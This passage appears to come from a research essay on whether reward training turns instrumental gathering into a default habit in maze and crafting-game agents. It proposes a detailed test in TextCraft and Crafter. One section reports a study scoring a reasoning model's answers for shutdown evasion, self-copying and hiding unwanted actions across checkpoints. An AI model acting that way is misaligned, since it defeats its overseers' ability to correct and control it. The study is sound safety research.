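For an untrained agent, the fitted model gives a blue diamond a value of −1.57, or a 17% chance of being reached. Training has to raise this by 3.00 to reach 1.43. With k at 5.09 for blue and 3.75 for diamond, the total is 8.84. Blue therefore gains 3.00 × 5.09/8.84 = 1.73, and diamond gains the other 1.27. The same calculation with the published parameters gives these values for longer sequences:

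| Goals in training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.92 | −1.11 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| Blue diamond | 0.81 | −1.16 | 0.63 | −0.58 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0.51 | 1.55 |
| Red cross only | −1.05 | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | −1.07 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

After training on the blue diamond and then the red cross, a blue diamond still has a value of 1.17. The model predicts that the agent would reach one on its own 76% of the time, only slightly below the 81% before the second stage. The old values persist because the second stage mainly changes the values of red and cross.

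The last row shows both strengthening and inhibition. Red was already valuable after the first stage, so the red cross needed to gain only 1.47 to reach the limit, compared with 2.82 for an untrained agent. About a third of that gain went to red, and the cross shape ended at 0.28 instead of 1.63. Similarly, an agent in a crafting game could have less to gain from learning exactly what a new task requires if a general tendency to gather already earns most of the reward.

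When a training maze contains a second, unrewarded object, the model also lowers the value of that object's features in proportion to how likely the agent is to choose it. The model therefore predicts that adding blue diamonds to the second-stage mazes would weaken the old preference. Brown and Young exclude mazes with unrewarded objects from their analysis of persistence, so the analysis does not test this prediction.

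On the data used to fit it, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This fell to 79.0% when the researchers also left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. For unseen training sequences, the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices (lower is better) was 0.153 for the model and 0.368 for random guessing. A model that adds up feature values scored 0.125 even when those values were fitted directly to each agent's choices.

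A version of the model that used only the last stage of training scored 0.207, so the first stage helps predict what an agent will do. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.155, almost as well as the full model, so either order effects are a small part of the overall pattern or the model captures them poorly.

### What a written goal changes

In Brown and Young's test, neither object is the right choice. Nothing in the maze tells the agent to go to the cross, so an agent that goes to the diamond isn't disobeying an instruction. These networks can learn of a new goal only through further training, whereas a language model can be told in writing, before it takes a step, to drink from the lake. This difference makes a gathering default less likely, and a language model would probably continue with its old goal less often than the maze results suggest.

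But an agent may have the relevant information and not use it. The keys agent could see the chests and its own inventory. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent kept following, even though its inputs included the negative rewards it was receiving. Gopher asked what 6 was even though its instructions were to give the answer once all the variables were known. The swapped-task results of Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest the same about language models trained with GRPO, which repeated the old action more often even though the new task was in the prompt.

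A model that learned to follow instructions in pretraining should be less likely to develop a default tendency to gather. The inhibition results suggest that if following the stated goal already earns most of the reward, training has little left to improve and would do little to strengthen a separate tendency. This protection should be weakest in small models that fail most crafting tasks at first.

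Pretraining could also have the opposite effect. A model trained on many Minecraft guides may already tend to start by gathering wood, and rewards for goals that need wood could strengthen this tendency, just as the second stage strengthened the preference for red. Crafter prompts also share text, as a red diamond and a red cross share a colour, and this adds to the risk. If training ties gathering to this shared description of the game instead of the sentence that names the goal, the habit will carry over to the new goal.

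In one of its errors, the keys agent apparently mistook pictures in its inventory for keys in the maze. This error is unlikely in a text game, where an inventory line listing two logs doesn't look like a tree, so it shouldn't count as evidence about language models.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of Brown and Young's second stage is further training in an environment with nothing to gather, as when Xi and colleagues trained their TextCraft agents in WebShop. There too, the new rewards would never discourage an agent from gathering by default.

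## How to test whether gathering has become a default

To find out whether a trained language model gathers by default, researchers have to give it goals that need no materials and count what it collects anyway. Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that trained a language model in a crafting game and then ran this test. The test is therefore a proposal, although published studies have tried most of its parts separately.

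The nearest before-and-after comparison measures a model's written answers rather than its gathering. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model with public checkpoints. The prompts test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions, and another model judged the answers.

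The share of answers showing such behaviour was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning it reached 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The peak is uncertain, because the rise during reinforcement learning amounts to only six prompts and a second judge agreed with the first on just 55% of the answers at step 200. The later fall is much larger. Comparing only the supervised and final versions would have shown a decrease and missed the earlier increase. A test of gathering should therefore include several checkpoints, especially early ones, because a default would probably form while the model is still unreliable at gathering.

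### Three kinds of goal

The test uses three kinds of goal in situations that are otherwise as similar as possible:

- **Gathering needed.** The agent can't reach the goal without collecting materials.
- **Gathering useless.** The goal requires no further materials, but the agent has enough time to collect some and still succeed.
- **Gathering harmful.** The goal requires no further materials, and collecting any makes the agent run out of time.

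Goals for which gathering is useless are the most sensitive test for a weak gathering habit, because nothing discourages it. But taking an unneeded log is only a minor mistake if it doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Goals for which gathering is harmful show whether the habit persists when it makes the agent lose its reward. Goals that require gathering show whether the agent can still play.

### Counting the excess

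Excess gathering is the amount of material an agent collects beyond what its stated goal requires. Researchers can calculate this excess, E, the same way as for saved TextCraft attempts, except that the required amount of each material now excludes what the agent holds at the start. The main result is the share of episodes in which E is above zero, and the average of E shows how large the excess is.

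The measure depends on how much the agent gathers, not when, because gathering first can be good play. In *SynAct* (2026), an expert's rules for TextCraft tell the agent to calculate the total amount of each raw material it needs and collect it all before crafting. With these rules in the prompt, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points. An agent that follows them exactly has an excess of zero.

In Crafter, an agent can put down a block of stone and mine it again, but this should not count as collecting two blocks. Stone that the agent has to mine to clear a path should count as required.

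The test also has to use a goal that the agent was given. In *SCALAR* (2026), Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues trained one agent specifically to collect a diamond in a Crafter-like game, and it almost never made swords, while ordinary agents made them in more than 80% of episodes. The ordinary agents' sword-making isn't a default, because they earned rewards for every achievement, including swords, and nobody had told them to look for a diamond.

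Researchers can check the counting program on agents whose tendencies they already know. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025), a collection of agents, recordings and tools for research in Crafter, includes two small expert agents trained with the same rewards for achievements and health and the same penalty for dying. One of them also earned 0.1 for each item added to its inventory and lost 0.1 for each item it placed, so that it could not profit from placing and re-mining stone. The program should show that this agent collects more. CrafterDojo has 10,000 recorded episodes from each expert, with the inventory at every step, so the check requires no new training. But neither expert takes a goal as input, so the check tests only the counting.

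### A worked example in TextCraft

Suppose reward training used only targets that contain wood, and the agent always started with an empty inventory. A suitable test target is the andesite wall from a task in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which contains no wood. The requirements follow from three recipes:

1. The wall takes 6 andesite.
2. Each round of the andesite recipe turns 1 diorite and 1 cobblestone into 2 andesite. Three rounds use 3 diorite and 3 cobblestone.
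3. Each round of the diorite recipe turns 2 quartz and 2 cobblestone into 2 diorite. Two rounds use 4 quartz and 4 cobblestone, and leave 1 diorite over.

The agent therefore needs 4 quartz and 7 cobblestone, and six crafting commands.

| Gathering is | Starting inventory | Turns allowed | Materials still required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Empty | 20 | 4 quartz, 7 cobblestone |
| Useless | 4 quartz, 7 cobblestone | 20 | None |
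| Harmful | 4 quartz, 7 cobblestone | 6 | None |

In the last two rows, every successful "get" command adds to the excess. Under the six-turn limit, one such command makes success impossible. The prompt should state the limit and show the inventory at every step so that the agent doesn't use a turn checking it. TextCraft-Synth, a published variant of the game, provides the ingredients in advance. Its prompt, given in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), states that the agent's existing inventory is sufficient.

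The item the agent takes can also indicate why it gathered. If it takes a log, it may have learned to collect wood by default. Taking more quartz would suggest a general routine of gathering before crafting, or an arithmetic mistake. Taking a stick is harder to interpret, because the recipe list includes a lever that requires one, and the agent may have followed that recipe by mistake.

The test prompt should ask for an exact number of the target item and should not permit extras. *BiPACE* (2026), a study that trains TextCraft agents by reward, uses a prompt that allows the agent to make more of the target than the goal requires, which gives it a reason to collect extra materials.

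### A worked example in Crafter

In the Crafter version of the test, the player can start with an empty inventory, a tree directly to the west, and five cells of open grass to the east, with a lake beyond them. The shortest route to a drink takes six actions (five moves and one "Do"). Collecting one piece of wood first adds two actions, one to face the tree and one to chop it.

| Gathering is | Goal in the prompt | Actions allowed | Wood required |
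|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Place a table | 100 | The cost of a table |
| Useless | Drink from the lake | 100 | None |
| Harmful | Drink from the lake | 7 | None |

With seven actions, the agent can make one slip and still drink, but it can't chop the tree.

The episode should end as soon as the agent reaches its goal. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this setup in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. One written goal defines the reward, and success resets the game. If the goal is to drink from a lake, wood collected on the way then has no later use. A few spare pieces could be sensible preparation if the game continued after the drink.

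Park and colleagues used a similar design to test whether an agent follows instructions. Their agent had ten steps to complete each of six short tasks and started with the necessary items, for example three wood and one stone for a stone sword. They ran 100 episodes per task and measured success and completion time. Ten steps leave time to collect something nearby and still finish such a task, so counting the materials collected would mostly test whether the agent gathers when gathering is useless. Under a tighter limit, gathering would be harmful because it would use steps the agent needs to finish the task.

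Other goals could specify a quantity. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) includes separate Craftax goals for holding one to nine pieces of wood, and its agent achieved them 90% to 100% of the time. A goal such as collecting three pieces and then walking to the lake would show whether an agent stops at three. Researchers could also change a recipe, as Zabounidis and colleagues did when they raised the wood needed for a table from 2 to 3. An agent that gathers to meet its goal should collect one more piece when the prompt gives the new recipe.

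### Four versions of one model

The test compares four versions of the same model:

1. The original model, before any training in the game.
2. The model after supervised fine-tuning on recorded play.
3. The supervised model after reinforcement fine-tuning on goals that all need gathering.
4. The supervised model after the same amount of reinforcement fine-tuning on mixed goals.

Both reinforcement runs start from the same supervised model, so a difference between them can't come from imitation. The mixed goals are included because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue, training can leave a substitute goal in place when situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. Gathering should lower the reward for a substantial share of the mixed goals, perhaps a fifth. If gathering is merely useless, all the attempts may succeed, and then the update won't discourage it.

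The goals in the final test should not appear in either kind of training. Otherwise, a model trained on mixed goals could learn to leave trees alone whenever the prompt mentions a lake. Training could use goals such as finding a cow or going to sleep, and the test could use the goal of reaching a lake.

A fifth version, trained by reward on tasks with nothing to collect, would also be useful. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that GRPO made a model more likely to continue an old action after its task changed, so any reward training might weaken a model's attention to its goal. If the fifth version also gathered more, the rewards for gathering would not be the main cause.

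Every version of the model plays in two settings. In one, it can write anything, including a plan, before each action. In the other, the program accepts only the name of an action. If a model collects needless wood only when it writes plans, the plans probably lead it to do so. If it collects needless wood only when it can't write, it has the habit, but written reasoning overrides it. The researchers should not supply plans themselves, because human plans steered the trained Crafter agents in *Learning When to Plan*.

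Suppressing plans may also make a model play worse, especially if it always wrote them in training. The drop in its success rate on goals that need gathering measures this effect.

### How many episodes and training runs

Suppose the original model gathers needlessly in 10% of episodes and the trained model in 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of episodes per model is about

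n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97.

A slightly more exact formula gives 100 episodes per model, which is enough for each combination of goal and plan setting if the effect is this large. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680, and from 5% to 6% more than 8,000.

These figures assume that the episodes are independent. The TextCraft set in *Agent-Omit* (2026) has only 90 test tasks, and not all of them will suit this test, so researchers may have to repeat some. If they play each task m times and the results on the same task have correlation ρ, they need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many episodes. With five attempts per task and a correlation of 0.2, a test that needed 100 episodes needs 180. Crafter can generate a new world for every episode, which avoids most of this problem.

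It helps to test each version of the model on the same worlds and tasks, because this removes much of the variation that arises when some tasks are more likely than others to lead to gathering. Alparslan and colleagues gave each version of their model the same prompts, so they could see which answers had changed. Between the supervised and final versions, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour they were studying and 3 started to.

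More episodes can't make up for having only one training run, since runs with identical settings can end very differently, as they did in the chest game. If the training method produced a gathering habit in 30% of runs, there would still be a 17% chance that none of five runs showed it.

Five runs for each kind of reinforcement training would be a reasonable minimum. With five models trained only on gathering goals and five trained on mixed goals, the probability that every model in one group would gather more than every model in the other by chance is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. With three runs each, it would be 10%. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, averaged their Crafter results over five runs. Stanić and colleagues used ten, though with far smaller networks than a typical language model.

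### Other reasons an agent might gather

Gathering can be sensible in a survival game even when the goal doesn't mention it, because the agent may need the materials later. Park and colleagues saw their experts use blocks to build shelters, stop arrows and cross water, so an agent walking to a lake at dusk might have a use for stone. One way to remove this reason is to change the game. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to choose goals for a smaller network in a version of Crafter without enemies, hunger or thirst. The same changes should apply during training and testing, and the prompt should mention them, since an agent that still expects zombies has reason to prepare for them.

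An agent may collect too much because it has the recipe wrong. The language model in *SCALAR* first estimated that a diamond required 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the estimates to knowledge of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three iron instead of one. Their paper also gives two figures for the wood needed to make a table, 4 in an example and 2 in an experiment. Researchers running the test should therefore take the quantities from the game's code and include them in the prompt.

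*PGPO* (2025) includes a TextCraft record in which the agent's inventory listed an ink sac and a wither rose, but the agent wrote that it had no ingredients and fetched both again. To detect such misreadings, researchers can ask a separate copy of the model to state the goal, its inventory and what it still needs. Asking the playing agent before it acts could change its behaviour.

A second model can then read only the actions and guess the instruction. Yang and colleagues used a prompt like this to label recorded play in Crafter. If the separate copy correctly names the lake but the second model guesses "collect wood", the agent is less likely to have misread the instruction.

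**Loss of skill.** An agent that has forgotten how to find water may wander among trees and chop them. Its performance on goals that need gathering is one check, but removing the trees and seeing whether it reaches the water is more direct. This is practical because Stanić and colleagues built versions of Crafter with different numbers of trees. If the agent reaches the water only when there are no trees, it can still navigate and the trees are distracting it.

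Some tree chopping may be exploration, since a model that samples its actions will sometimes chop a tree by chance. Researchers can compare the model's chopping rate with that of an agent that acts at random under the same time limit. They can have the model always choose its most probable text, as Alparslan and colleagues did. They can also place a cow as close to the player as the tree. With hunger removed, neither the cow nor the tree is useful, so an agent that is only exploring should hit the cow about as often as it chops the tree, unless it already had a preference before training.

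A tendency to gather may predate reinforcement fine-tuning. The original model's gathering rate on the same tasks gives a baseline for any habit from pretraining. The supervised model's rate helps separate the effects of imitation and reward, since its difference from the baseline reflects imitation and any further change after reinforcement fine-tuning reflects reward.

Some training methods would hide a gathering habit. Qi and colleagues filter out actions that don't suit the current goal, and relax the filter during part of training. If a filter prevents an agent from chopping trees on its way to the lake, the test measures the filter's effect instead of the agent's habit. The models should therefore play the test without a filter.

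### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| No version collects more under useless or harmful goals than the original model | Gathering still depends on the goal |
| The original model gathers needlessly, and training changes little | The tendency comes from pretraining or the prompt |
| The rate rises after supervised training and stays there | The model learned the habit by imitation |
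| The rate rises only after reinforcement on goals that all need gathering | Reward produced a default, and mixed goals prevented it |
| The rate rises after both kinds of reinforcement | The mixed goals gave too little pressure, or reward training weakened attention to the goal in general |
| The rate rises under useless goals but not harmful ones | The default is weak, and the agent drops it when it is costly |
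| The rate rises under both, and the model can state the goal correctly | The default is strong |
| Success also falls on goals that need gathering | The model may have lost skill, so the result is unclear |
| Some runs show a large rise and others none | The training method can produce a default but does not do so reliably |

The fourth result, together with a rise under harmful goals, would be the clearest evidence that reward can turn planned gathering into a default. It still wouldn't show that the model wants wood, because a learned association could produce the same counts.

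If the model never gathers needlessly with a tree beside it, it may still have a habit of gathering that depends on something missing from the test, such as the exact wording of the training prompts. To check for this, the researchers should include some test prompts that differ from the training prompts only in the sentence that names the goal.

### What the fast versions of Crafter make practical

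Craftax-Classic is a version of Crafter rewritten to run on graphics processors. Qi and colleagues describe it as faithful to the original and 250 times faster. CrafterDojo uses it, and Park and colleagues compared its speed with that of a Minecraft simulator on the same machine. They estimate that obtaining wood takes 0.1 seconds in Craftax-Classic and 7.8 seconds in Minecraft, and that obtaining a diamond takes 7.8 seconds in Craftax-Classic and about 11 minutes in Minecraft. These estimates include the time their small agents took to choose actions.

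For small networks, this makes many training runs practical. Zabounidis and colleagues ran a billion steps in about an hour on one H100 data-centre graphics processor. Park and colleagues trained each expert for 10 billion steps in about ten hours on a single consumer graphics card.

A language model benefits less from a fast game, because writing its replies takes far longer than running the game. It also needs the game as text, which *GlyphBench* (2026) provides for Craftax as a small map of symbols and an inventory list.

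Testing would take little compute compared with training. The 12 models would be the original, one supervised model and five from each of the two kinds of reinforcement. Running each model for 100 episodes on every combination of three kinds of goal and two plan settings would take 7,200 episodes in one game. At an average of 20 actions per episode, the models would write 144,000 replies, while the small student model of Sorokin and colleagues played for tens of millions of steps in training.

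The ten reinforcement runs would account for most of the cost. Researchers could first run the whole experiment with a small language model like that student, to check that the measure works and see how much results vary between runs before paying for larger ones. They could then repeat the most informative conditions with a pretrained model of several billion parameters. The larger model would still be needed because the small one starts with no information about what wood is for and little training in following instructions, so it may develop a default more easily.
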